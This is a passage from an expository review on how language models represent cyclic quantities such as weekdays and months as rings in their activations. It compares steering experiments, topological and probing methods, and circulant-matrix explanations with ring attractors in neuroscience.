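The team also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path through the output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path of activations matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. This is good evidence that the curve captures something about how late activations determine the output, because the search did not use the curve as its target.

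Distances between points along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, but this mainly confirms the order and spacing of the days. Any two closed curves that pass through the same seven days in the same order, with equal spacing, would have a correlation of 1. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of the study by the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the match between activations and behaviour striking because the two need not align at all. That is true in general, but some agreement is likely when only a few layers separate the activation from the output and the output is itself a weekday.

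### Seven low-sensitivity regions

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the points between days represent anything in the model, since a smooth curve and smoothly changing probabilities do not show that they do. They steered at a much earlier layer, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". They drew a closed curve through the average activation for each day at layer 2 and moved the day token's activation around it in equal steps. Near each day, a step barely changed the activations at the end of the sentence in layer 28. Between days, the same step changed them a lot, so the model's response followed a staircase pattern.

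They also measured sensitivity directly, by calculating how much a very small change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. The map had seven regions of low sensitivity, one around each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the curve like spokes. For small movements along the curve, sensitivity in Llama was 3.7 times as high between days as at them, compared with 6.7 times in Mistral and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. With all directions taken together, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The seven states are therefore clearest for movement around the ring, and they are barely visible in GPT-2 XL.

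When the team removed the names of the days from the model's possible outputs, the effect became smaller but still had seven peaks. It also appeared in randomly chosen groups of other words. These results suggest that the pattern did not come only from the scores the model gives to the names of the days.

### Looking for values between the days

The team then tested whether the gaps between days on the ring could represent time of day, since late on Monday is close to Tuesday. If the ring represented time continuously, the hours of one day should spread over roughly the whole distance between neighbouring days, which was 44° to 60°. In sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° from the day's average position. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation among the average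 activations for different hours lay outside the plane of the weekday ring.

The team also tested whether small shifts matter, using sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's activation up to halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change along a direction that separates early from late times, rather than around the ring, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not by position around the weekday ring.

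A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday could also represent uncertainty about which day is meant. The team wrote 6,720 sentences of the form "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with different pairs of days and degrees of confidence. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring without moving around it. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the average offset from the nearest spoke hardly changed (0.19 and 0.22 of the distance between days). When a sentence favoured the second day, 76% to 95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke.

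The team had to separate the activations into two groups before averaging them, because if half lie near Monday and half near Wednesday, the overall average falls between the two days, where there are no activations. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty gave the same pattern, but the groups overlapped when the two days were neighbours. The team also took its readings at the full stop at the end of the sentence. In ordinary text, the ring is much weaker after the day's own token, so uncertainty might have a different form closer to the day.

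For the natural-text test, the team took 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens from web pages, each ending in a weekday, and used 32,799 of them for the main analysis. Activations for the same day typically scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart, so the activations appeared to fill the gaps between days. To remove any shift that the preceding words cause in all seven days alike, the team replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. This subtraction would not remove a rotation around the ring. The scatter fell to 0.23 and the activations formed seven clusters, so the context had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

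This evidence shows that when a token names a particular day, the preceding words do not push its activation into the gaps between days. The model may still use intermediate points where the text names no single day.

### Why one study found a smooth ring

Gupta and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the layer at which each team steered. Close to the output, the model converts an activation into scores for the possible answers fairly directly, so a gradual change in the activation gives a gradual change in probability. After a change at an early layer, the many layers that follow can amplify some differences and suppress others. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the contrast between days and gaps did become sharper through the later layers.

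They also repeated the test on the questions Wurgaft and colleagues used. Moving the starting day at layer 2 gave a stepped response, and moving the answer at layer 28 gave a smooth one. This comparison changes both the layer and the token. The team could not avoid this entirely, because the last token carries no answer at layer 2, and steering the starting day no longer works by layer 22. Steering the answer had no effect until layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found the sum.

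Wurgaft and colleagues show that following a path through the late activations can move probability from one day to the next without producing strange outputs. Halfway along this path, a model may give Monday and Tuesday equal probability, but splitting probability between two days does not require representing a moment between them. Gupta and colleagues instead show how later layers respond to early activations. In Llama and Mistral, these layers treat a range of early activations near each day as nearly the same.

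### Stable regions and basins of attraction

In a network whose activity settles over time, a basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end up at the same stable state. The low-sensitivity regions resemble these basins because small changes within them have little effect later. But a ring attractor would preserve movements along the ring, whereas the model suppresses them around each weekday, so the pattern looks more like seven separate stable states.

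A badly tuned compass would have stable headings of this kind. In the six-neuron ring that Noorman and colleagues analysed, with J₁ = 3, a bump 5° from a stable heading moves to within about 0.4° of it in one second.

A transformer has no recurrent loop in which an activation could settle back after a change. The activation at layer 28 also contains different information from the one at layer 2, so it cannot return to its earlier state as a bump returns to its normal shape. The measurements show that a small change near a weekday has less effect than an equal change between weekdays, but not that the change dies away. Its effect could still grow from layer to layer, but by less than it would between weekdays. The laser experiment did measure recovery, because the team stopped the light and then watched the bump settle.

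### Which ring is discrete

Noorman and colleagues found that the bump in the fly's compass can stop almost anywhere, although theorists had expected a few favoured headings because the compass has so few neurons. The weekday ring seems to be the reverse case. A language model has thousands of dimensions in which to place a smooth curve, and researchers can easily draw one through the seven days, but the model responds mostly to which day is nearest.

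The number of units is therefore a poor guide to whether a ring is continuous, and the variable it represents may matter more. A fly passes through every heading as it turns, so a compass that jumped between eight headings would often be wrong by several degrees. There are only seven weekdays, so a model gains little from distinguishing points between Monday and Tuesday. Merging small variations in the activations for each day could even help, because those activations shift with the surrounding words. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete for this reason. Their results can't show whether language models make all rings discrete or only those that represent discrete things.

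Wurgaft and colleagues studied a continuous variable, the position of a car in a valley, using a small recurrent network rather than a language model. They trained the network to predict video frames of the car, then steered its activations along a curve that followed the car's position. The predicted images showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they steered along a straight line instead, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. The curve closes into a loop even though the car's position is not circular, because the network's activations are similar at the two ends of the track. The smooth images show that points along the curve can represent real intermediate positions, but the team did not map how sensitivity varies along it. For language models, Gupta and colleagues suggest repeating their tests on colour, which varies continuously.

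## Neuroscience tests applied to language models

Researchers usually find rings in language models by averaging the activations for each value and plotting the averages, or by training a probe on labelled examples. Chaudhuri and colleagues found the ring in mouse neural activity without using the measured headings, and found it again during REM sleep. Researchers have applied some of the methods behind that result to language models, mostly to answer other questions. Other methods have worked on brains, but nobody appears to have tried them on a language model.

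### Barcodes without a named variable

Of these tests, persistent homology is the furthest along. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) applied it to four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters during fine-tuning, which is further training, here on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or both. At each checkpoint they ran 750 prompts and computed barcodes for the cloud of points formed by the activations at each prompt's last token. The loops changed fastest early on. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, more of the change fell in the first third of training than when the checkpoints were in random order. Simpler measures, such as how far the centre of the cloud had moved, also showed the early burst but soon returned to normal, while the barcodes kept changing.

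So barcodes can detect changes in real activations that simpler measures miss. But these prompts did not vary along a single circular variable, so a loop in the cloud does not necessarily represent anything. *TIPS* (2026) builds a separate cloud from the tokens of each question, and its loops reflect how those tokens are arranged. *HOLE* (2025), which applies persistent homology to the activations of neural networks, comes closer in principle to detecting a ring. It notes that a loop within the activations for a single class would indicate that they lie on a ring.

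To repeat the mouse experiment, researchers need a point cloud in which one circular variable takes all its values while everything else stays the same or averages out. Such a cloud is easy to get from a small transformer, where *Topological Signatures of Grokking* followed one loop through training on addition modulo 197. Getting one from a language model requires deliberate sampling.

### Choosing between candidate angles

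A barcode can show that the data contain a loop, but not what the loop represents. Grande and Meila's program CIRCOL takes a loop and a researcher's list of candidate angles, and selects the candidate that best explains the loop. For each pair of nearby data points, it computes the change in the candidate angle, measured the shorter way around the circle. It combines these changes over the loop to get the number of turns the candidate makes as the data go around once. On clean data this is a whole number, and a candidate that scores zero does not explain the loop. CIRCOL also computes an energy for each candidate by summing the squares of the changes, with weights that correct for uneven sampling. Among the candidates that go around the loop, it picks the one with the lowest energy.

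Suppose the data are seven points for the weekdays, in calendar order around a circle. The table lists each day's change for three candidates, in sevenths of a turn, starting from Monday.

| Candidate | Changes around the loop | Turns | Energy relative to calendar order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar order | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-sevenths of a turn per day | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 |
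| Alphabetical order | −3, 1, −2, 3, 2, 1, −2 | 0 | 4.6 |

Alphabetical order also places all seven days around a circle, but its changes cancel, so it does not explain this loop. The second candidate does go around the loop, with four times the energy. Grande and Meila found that doubling the true angle on a noisy artificial circle also gave about four times the energy, with two turns.

They then used recordings of head-direction cells from the mouse postsubiculum. When the list included the tracked head direction, CIRCOL gave it a score close to one turn. In a harder test, they removed the tracked angle, chose seven cells whose preferred directions covered the circle, and treated the cells' order as unknown. CIRCOL picked the correct order from the 7!/(7 × 2) = 360 possible orders around a circle, ignoring starting point and direction of travel.

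The seven weekdays pose this problem, but Grande and Meila tested CIRCOL only on artificial data, molecules and the mouse recordings. CIRCOL would also need a clear loop, which a few outliers in the middle can hide. It can't identify a variable that the researcher left off the list.

### Displacing the residual stream

Neuroscientists also study how the activity of a population of neurons changes over time. A single forward pass through a transformer has no time dimension, so Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treat the layers as time steps in *Transformer Dynamics*. They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B before each attention block and each MLP, which gives 64 time steps for the model's 32 layers.

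Fernando and Guitchounts looked for attractors by displacing, or "teleporting", the activation to points on a grid spanned by the first two principal components and following it through the next 12 steps. Activations displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards the normal path, while those displaced at layers 0 and 31 often ended up far from it. They conclude that the lower layers behave most like an attractor, although in their results activations recovered best when displaced in the middle of the model.

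Fernando and Guitchounts measured how activations returned to one average path, with no circular variable to compare it against. Their experiment therefore did not separate pushes along a ring from pushes off it, as the laser experiment on flies did. If activations returned to the average path completely, the model would lose whatever value they carried. The displacement was also drastic, because moving an activation onto a two-dimensional plane sets every component outside the plane to its average. Fernando and Guitchounts used a single prompt, and they acknowledge that a model might respond differently to subtler changes, such as activations swapped in from other inputs.

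They also plotted each coordinate of the residual stream against its rate of change from layer to layer, and counted an average of 10.7 rotations, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. These rotations are weak evidence for a ring. A point in such a plot moves right while its value is rising and left while it is falling, so any value that repeatedly rises and falls will produce rotations.

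*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) uses measures from research on how waking brains differ from unconscious ones. It tests whether a transformer's activations as a whole differ between conditions, which is even further from testing for a ring.

Fixed-point analysis, another standard method, does not carry over directly to transformers. The version in the CANNs toolkit by He and colleagues finds the states that a recurrent network's update leaves unchanged. A ring attractor should have a whole circle of these states. A transformer has no such repeated update. Researchers could feed one layer's output back into it many times, but the model never does this when it runs.

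### Whether sparse autoencoders capture whole curves

Interpretability researchers have their own methods for finding curves, including sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder could represent the weekday circle with two or three dictionary directions that are active for every day, or with a separate direction for each day. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the first arrangement capture and the second tiling. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how well small groups of directions could rebuild known curves, such as those for days, colours and temperatures. Adding directions kept improving the rebuilt curves well after the group had more directions than the curve had dimensions. They use the term dilution for this state between capture and tiling, in which many partly redundant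 directions share one curve.

Individual features had smooth, overlapping response ranges, much like the tuning curves of neurons. Most autoencoders represented years with some features that were active once every ten years and others that indicated the decade, which fits the period of 10 that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers. But different types of autoencoder divided the weekdays among their features differently, so the division depends partly on the type of autoencoder used.

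This matters for how researchers search for rings. Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary directions that point in similar directions. But features on opposite sides of a tiled ring need not be similar, so this search could split a ring into pieces or miss it. Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they are active, using the Ising model from physics, which neuroscientists have also used to infer couplings between cells in the retina. If sᵢ is 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it is not, the model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

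exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The h terms account for how often each feature is active overall. The J terms capture the remaining dependence between pairs of features. J is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. A Monday feature and a Thursday feature would have a strongly negative J, which links them just as well as a positive one.

The J terms clearly separated nine features into three groups of three, for colours, days and temperatures, while the similarity of their directions did not. The same procedure then found groups without labels for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the procedure as a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

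### Fitting a curve to known values

If researchers already know the variable, they can fit the curve directly. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, does this for curves that share their space with many other features. An ordinary linear probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year. Modell's probe learns the target as well, by finding a function f of the year z and weights w that together minimise

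Σ [f(zᵢ) − w · xᵢ − b]²

plus penalties for large weights and wiggly functions. It then finds a second function unrelated to the first, then a third, and so on. Each function becomes one coordinate of the curve.

Modell fitted the probe to Llama 2-7b's activations for 29,503 songs, films and books, and found a curve of release dates on which the decades were roughly separable. Adding points from this curve to the activations in early and middle layers shifted the model's answers towards the chosen year. But the added vectors were 100 times the size of the fitted curve, so the oversized-steering problem that Che and Li described applies. The probe may also need tens of thousands of examples for a large model.

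Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared several candidate shapes. For each shape, they calculated the ideal distance between every two values. On a unit circle, for example, two dates a fraction δ of a year apart are separated by a distance of 2 sin(πδ). They then found the linear projection that best reproduced these distances and scored it on held-out examples. Calendar dates fitted a circle, while other quantities formed lines or clusters. The scores for different shapes were often close, so the team repeated the fits and tested whether the differences were statistically significant. The best-fitting shape could also change when they asked a different question about the same text.

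A good fit is less informative when there are few values. The average activations for seven weekdays will usually span six dimensions, so a linear projection can send them to any seven points, including points on a circle in alphabetical order. A test can avoid this problem by holding out whole values, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with numbers. Holding out only some sentences is not enough, because the same seven days appear in the rest.

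The fitted shape may also belong to a different variable from the one being tested. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in three language models doing two-digit addition and multiplication. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 comes from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit of the answer could be reading the product 21 instead. Rybakken and colleagues similarly considered whether their mouse cells followed gaze rather than head direction.

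Kumar and colleagues therefore removed the directions for related quantities, which they had listed in advance, and fitted the shapes again. They count a shape as "owned" by a quantity only if the evidence for it rises after the removal, and as "inherited" otherwise. This rule is strict, since a shape that the removal leaves unchanged also counts as inherited. They classed 81% of 1,330 cases as inherited, where a case is one quantity at one layer of one model, with one way of preparing the data.

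The best-supported shape was usually a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the value, and was a plain circle in only 4 of 1,457 fits. Removing a shape's directions affected the model's answers about equally often for owned and inherited shapes. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests, which required that the quantity be decodable, have a well-supported shape, own that shape, and affect the answer.

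### Seven points can pass for a circle

A loop can pass a barcode test without being continuous. For example, if seven points are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 2 sin(180°/7) = 0.868 apart, so the loop appears at that scale. At 1.564, points two steps apart also connect, but the triangles this creates lie around the rim. Any triangle that covers the centre has a side at least three steps long, so the loop lasts until 1.950, the distance between points three steps apart.

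On a densely sampled circle of radius 1, the loop appears near 0 and fills in at 1.732, the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. Seven evenly spaced points contain no equilateral triangle, so their loop fills in later. It lasts for 1.082, which would count as a long bar in most data, so a long bar for a loop is not evidence that anything lies between the points.

The bars for separate pieces are more useful here. Seven points begin as seven pieces, and six of their bars end at 0.868, when neighbours connect. On the densely sampled circle, all but one of the bars end almost immediately. If activations from different sentences form a tight cluster for each weekday, there should be many short bars within the clusters and six long ones for the gaps between clusters.

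Scatter can hide the gaps between a model's representations of the seven days of the week. It did so in ordinary web text until Gupta and colleagues removed the shifts that all seven days shared. Without that correction, seven separate states could pass tests for both a loop and continuity.

Using a variable with more values helps only if the model represents those values at distinct points. On a circle of radius 1, 365 evenly spaced dates would be 0.017 apart. If the activations followed only the month, the dates would instead form twelve clusters 0.52 apart, and the distances between dates would still fit a circle well. The bars for separate pieces would distinguish the two cases.

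### A sequence of tests

These methods fit together in a sequence, in which each step rules out a different way of being wrong.

| Step | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| Sample many contexts | A ring that depends on one sentence template |
| Remove shifts common to all values | Scatter from surrounding words that fills the hole or hides gaps |
| Test for a loop against shuffled data | A loop that arises by chance |
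| Assign angles without labels | A circle that comes from fitting to the labels |
| Check the spacing | The right order with steps too uneven for rotation |
| Check invariance across contexts | Unrelated rings in different contexts |
| Disturb the state | A ring that the model does not use |

Researchers have applied several of these steps to representations of weekdays, but no published study appears to have run the whole sequence on one ring in a language model. The first two steps are the easiest, and Gupta and colleagues have done both for weekdays.

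A suitable control for the loop test is to shuffle the values of each principal component separately across the samples. This keeps the spread of each component but breaks the coordination between them. It is closer to Gardner's control for grid cells than shuffling the names of the days, which has no effect because the barcode doesn't use them. The test should include more than two components, since *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that the months trace a circle with a ripple in a third component.

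A method such as SPUD can assign an angle to each activation before anyone looks at the labels. The probability that the seven days would then fall in calendar order by chance is 1 in 360. For the twelve months, it is about 1 in 20 million. But someone who searched 1,000 unrelated loops of seven points would expect about three to match the calendar by accident, so researchers should choose the layer and directions with one set of sentences and test the order with another.

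The choice of method also affects whether uneven spacing can be detected. With only seven points, each connected to its two neighbours, the basic least-squares method of De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson would place the days 51.4° apart regardless of the real distances between them. SPUD could reveal uneven steps. In the rings that Gupta and colleagues measured, neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Three steps could therefore span 132° to 180°, and a fixed rotation of 154.3° could miss the right day by almost half a step.

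Researchers can test invariance by fitting the angles on one kind of text, such as train timetables, and applying the same directions to another, such as diary entries. The ring may shift or turn as a whole, as it does in rats when a landmark moves, but the days should keep their relative positions. Tiblias and colleagues found that the shape can change with the question, so if the relative positions change, the ring might be specific to one task.

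The last step is to push the activation the same distance along the ring, off the ring and in random directions, then track all three changes through the later layers. If the model's answers shift with the push along the ring more than with the random pushes, the model can use the ring. If the push off the ring shrinks from layer to layer while the push along it remains, later layers are correcting errors much as a ring attractor does, though without settling into a stable state. Where possible, the new positions should come from real sentences. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the high sensitivity they found between weekdays could depend on how they drew the curve between those points.

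### Obstacles and advantages

Hue, the date and the time of day are better than weekdays for testing continuity, because weekdays have only seven values.

Many features also share the same space. In the arithmetic study by Kumar and colleagues, 78% to 91% of pairs of quantities had directions that overlapped more than expected by chance. A barcode of the whole residual stream is therefore unlikely to show a ring for any one feature, much as unrelated cells can hide the torus in grid-cell recordings. Researchers have to isolate the relevant directions first, and the labels they use to do so can affect the result.

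Researchers who test a language model also have to choose which layers and tokens to examine. Neuroscientists know from decades of recordings which brain areas contain head-direction cells. A model with 32 layers has 32 candidate sites at every token, and a ring may exist at only some of them. The unsupervised grouping by Bhalla and colleagues could narrow the search, but so far they have used it on only one layer of one model.

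Language models have no equivalent of sleep, during which the mouse's circuit kept running with little sensory input. A transformer computes nothing without tokens, and when it generates text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. For weekdays, though, the model can't copy a ring from its input, because it receives "Monday" and "Tuesday" as unrelated entries in a table. It must have learned any ring among their vectors during training.

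Despite these obstacles, researchers can record a language model's activity completely and control it exactly. They can run the same sentence seven times, changing only the day of the week, while a neuroscientist can't repeat a moment of a mouse's experience with only its heading changed. Researchers can also change the model's activity along two directions out of 4,096 and leave the rest unchanged.

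Sleep recordings in mice left open whether a ring arises where it was recorded or comes from elsewhere. Researchers could study a similar question more precisely in a language model by removing the weekday plane at an early layer and checking whether a ring reappears later. If it does, they could find the parts that rebuild it by blocking individual attention heads and MLPs until the ring no longer returns.

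## Mathematical explanations for circular codes

Language models learn during training to represent months and weekdays as circles, so something must favour that shape over others. Researchers have derived such circles from the statistics of the training data, from the operation a network has to perform, and from the number of dimensions available to it. Most of these derivations rely on one fact about matrices, which also applies to the weights of a ring attractor.

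### Why sines and cosines appear

Suppose the four seasons lie in order around a circle, and each pair has a score for how closely the two are related: 4 for a season with itself, 2 for neighbours and 1 for opposites.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The scores depend only on distance around the circle, so the matrix is circulant. We can give each season the cosine of its angle, which is 1 for spring, 0 for summer, −1 for autumn and 0 for winter. Multiplying by the matrix replaces each of these numbers with a sum of all four, weighted by that season's row. Spring becomes 4 − 1 = 3, autumn becomes 1 − 4 = −3, and summer and winter become 2 − 2 = 0. The result is the original list times 3, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. The list of sines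 (0, 1, 0, −1) is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. The other two eigenvectors are the constant list, with eigenvalue 9, and the alternating list (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 1.

Larger circles work the same way. An item at angle θ gives equal weight to the two items at a distance δ on either side of it, and

cos(n(θ + δ)) + cos(n(θ − δ)) = 2 cos(nδ) cos(nθ)

Multiplying a wave with n cycles around the circle by the matrix changes only the wave's size. The scaling factor, or eigenvalue, is the sum of c(δ) cos(nδ) over all the items, where c(δ) is the matrix entry for a distance δ. The sine and cosine waves have the same eigenvalue because the matrix entries depend only on distance, so the pair traces a circle rather than an ellipse.

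In the ring attractor that Noorman and colleagues analysed, the constant pattern has an eigenvalue of J₀, one cosine and one sine have J₁/2, and every other pattern has zero. When all the neurons are active, a small cosine-shaped disturbance grows at a rate of (J₁/2 − 1)/τ, where the −1 comes from the decay of each neuron's activity. The disturbance therefore grows only if J₁ is above 2, which is also the condition for a self-sustaining bump.

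### Circles from word statistics

Text contains circulant matrices too. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, measured how often pairs of words appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, for the 25,000 commonest words. If Pᵢⱼ is the share of all nearby pairs made up of words i and j, and Pᵢ is the overall frequency of word i, the co-occurrence matrix has the entries

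Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they appear together three times as often as that, and −2 if they never do.

Word embedding models such as word2vec learn one fixed vector for each word, and the dot products of these vectors approximate this matrix. The best approximation keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives a word one coordinate, equal to the word's entry in the eigenvector, scaled to length 1, times the square root of the eigenvalue. For the season matrix, leaving out the constant, the first two coordinates put the seasons on a circle of radius √(3/2), or about 1.22.

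In the matrix computed from Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and February have about the same entry as June and July. This translation symmetry makes the twelve-month block circulant. Karkada and colleagues proved that the principal components of the month vectors are sines and cosines of the time of year when the symmetry is exact and the vectors have enough dimensions. The proof does not assume that the model calculates with months.

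The symmetry fixes the shape of each wave but not its size, which depends on how quickly the association between two months weakens with the time between them. On Wikipedia it falls roughly as exp(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the interval and σ sets the rate, after adding the corresponding terms for earlier and later years. In units where a year has length 2, and with many evenly spaced dates, the wave that repeats n times a year has a squared amplitude of

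aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

The table gives each wave's share of the total variance for a slow fall (σ = 1, or six months) and a fast one (σ = 1/6, or one month).

| Cycles per year | σ = 1 | Share | σ = 1/6 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 59% | 0.262 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.049 | 16% | 0.159 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 7% | 0.096 | 12% |

With the slow fall, a plot of the first two components captures about 59% of the variance. With the fast fall, the loop bends through many dimensions, as a ring of head-direction cells does when their tuning curves are narrow. At σ = 1, the twice-a-year wave has about half the amplitude of the yearly one and bends the circle into a saddle, which Karkada and colleagues compare to a Pringles crisp.

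A sequence with two ends, such as the years from 1700 to 2020, gives an open curve. At σ = 1, its slowest wave completes about 0.65 of a cycle from the first year to the last, and the next completes about 1.05. These two waves form a horseshoe when plotted against each other, like the one PCA produces from positions along a corridor. The curve that Karkada and colleagues obtained from Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars because the large number of articles about those years breaks the symmetry there.

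The waves also explain why a linear probe can score highly on a curved code. Enough sines of the right sizes add up to nearly a straight line, so the probe can recover the year from the waves, and each extra wave makes it more precise. The same reasoning applies to the linear probe for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The language model Gemma 2 2B has much the same month circle in its residual stream. When the prompt contains only the name of a month, "May" is out of place, presumably because it is also a verb. When the prompt says the word is a month, the distortion fades from layer to layer. The theory describes fixed word vectors, so it doesn't explain this correction. It also predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes, because it assumes the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

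### When the months never meet

Karkada and colleagues set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months appeared near one another only by chance. With 1,000-dimensional vectors for the 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, which suggests that the circle does not come only from those entries. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months, by contrast, would push the entries towards −2 and change the statistics of other words.

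The reason is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose word i is most common at time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)], where g is a bump centred on zero. If words depend on one another only through the season, averaging over the year gives

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K measures how far the two seasonal bumps overlap. The whole set of seasonal words then has translation symmetry, and its largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of such words. Setting the months' entries to zero changes only 144 numbers, none of them larger than 2 in size, so it can't shift any eigenvalue by more than 24. When there are enough seasonal words, the leading eigenvectors barely change. January and February end up close together because they keep the same company.

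The vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words, so they keep the broad seasonal pattern and fill in the missing entries from it. With one dimension per word, they could reproduce the zeros exactly.

Karkada and colleagues tested whether other words could restore the order of the months by building small matrices from the months and a few helper words. Ten seasonal words were enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. As they added more helper words, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, and it fell faster with seasonal words than with random ones. So if a researcher removes lists of months from a training corpus and still finds a circle, it could have come from the remaining text.

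### Overlap that helps

Prieto and colleagues, in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, also traced the month circle to correlations in text, using a network with a different task. Their autoencoder receives a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia, compresses it into far fewer dimensions and tries to reconstruct it. Because there are fewer dimensions than words, the words' vectors overlap, and each word that is present adds to the scores of others:

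score of word i = |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

Here fᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if not, wᵢ is its vector, bᵢ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other words.

Earlier work on such networks treated the sum of these overlaps as noise. The network limits this noise by spreading the vectors apart, then removes what remains with a ReLU. When words are correlated, however, the overlap can be useful. For example, "December" raises the score for "Christmas", which helps because the two words often appear in the same passages. If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel.

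Sharing directions also reduces the sum of the squared weights. If each of d words needs a vector of length about 1, this sum is about d, but for a projection onto m shared directions it is only m. Weight decay and a shortage of dimensions therefore both favour vectors that follow the correlations in the data, and the correlations between months are circular.

The circular arrangement depends on the network having fewer dimensions than features. Prieto and colleagues generated 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a circular pattern. A ReLU autoencoder with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, and one with six to ten placed them in opposite pairs. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction. In the text data, the circle of months also disappeared as the network grew, while the first ten Roman numerals kept an orderly arrangement up to larger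 network sizes.

Word2vec keeps the circle of months even with a dimension for every word, because its dot products have to match the co-occurrence matrix. An autoencoder only has to reconstruct its input, so it can drop the circle once it has enough dimensions. A language model is probably closer to word2vec, because the similarity between January and February helps it predict which words will appear near either month.

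Neither account can explain the circles in modular addition. Each pair of numbers appears only once in the data, so no number is more strongly associated with some numbers than with others. Prieto and colleagues therefore separate "presence-coding" features, which record whether something is there, from "value-coding" features, which carry a quantity such as a coordinate or a cosine. When they kept the sine and cosine directions in their modular-addition network's embedding and replaced everything else with its average, accuracy stayed at 94%. Removing only the sine and cosine directions cut accuracy to 3%.

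### A fixed step as a linear map

A code for addition has to support movement. Suppose v(x) represents a position x among n places on a circle, and moving one place always multiplies the code by the same matrix A, wherever the move starts:

v(x + 1) = A v(x)

After n moves, the position is back where it began, so multiplying n times by A must leave every v(x) unchanged. Each eigenvalue of A must then be a number whose nth power is 1. These numbers are generally complex and represent rotations by multiples of 360°/n. With suitable axes, A is therefore a set of separate rotations, each in its own plane, and every coordinate of v is a sum of sines and cosines of x. A code with D dimensions has at most D/2 such planes, so a small code can contain only a few frequencies.

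Theorists use the same requirement to explain grid cells. The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) describes models in which each movement has its own weight matrix, which must update the code correctly from every position. This requirement forces the code to consist of a small number of Fourier features.

An animal walking across a field never has to return to its starting point, so in principle the matrices could stretch or shrink the code as well as rotate it. *On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (2020) analyses the case where they are rotations. It also considers the condition that small steps of equal length change the code by the same amount in every direction, and connects this condition to a class of hexagonal firing patterns like those of real grid cells.

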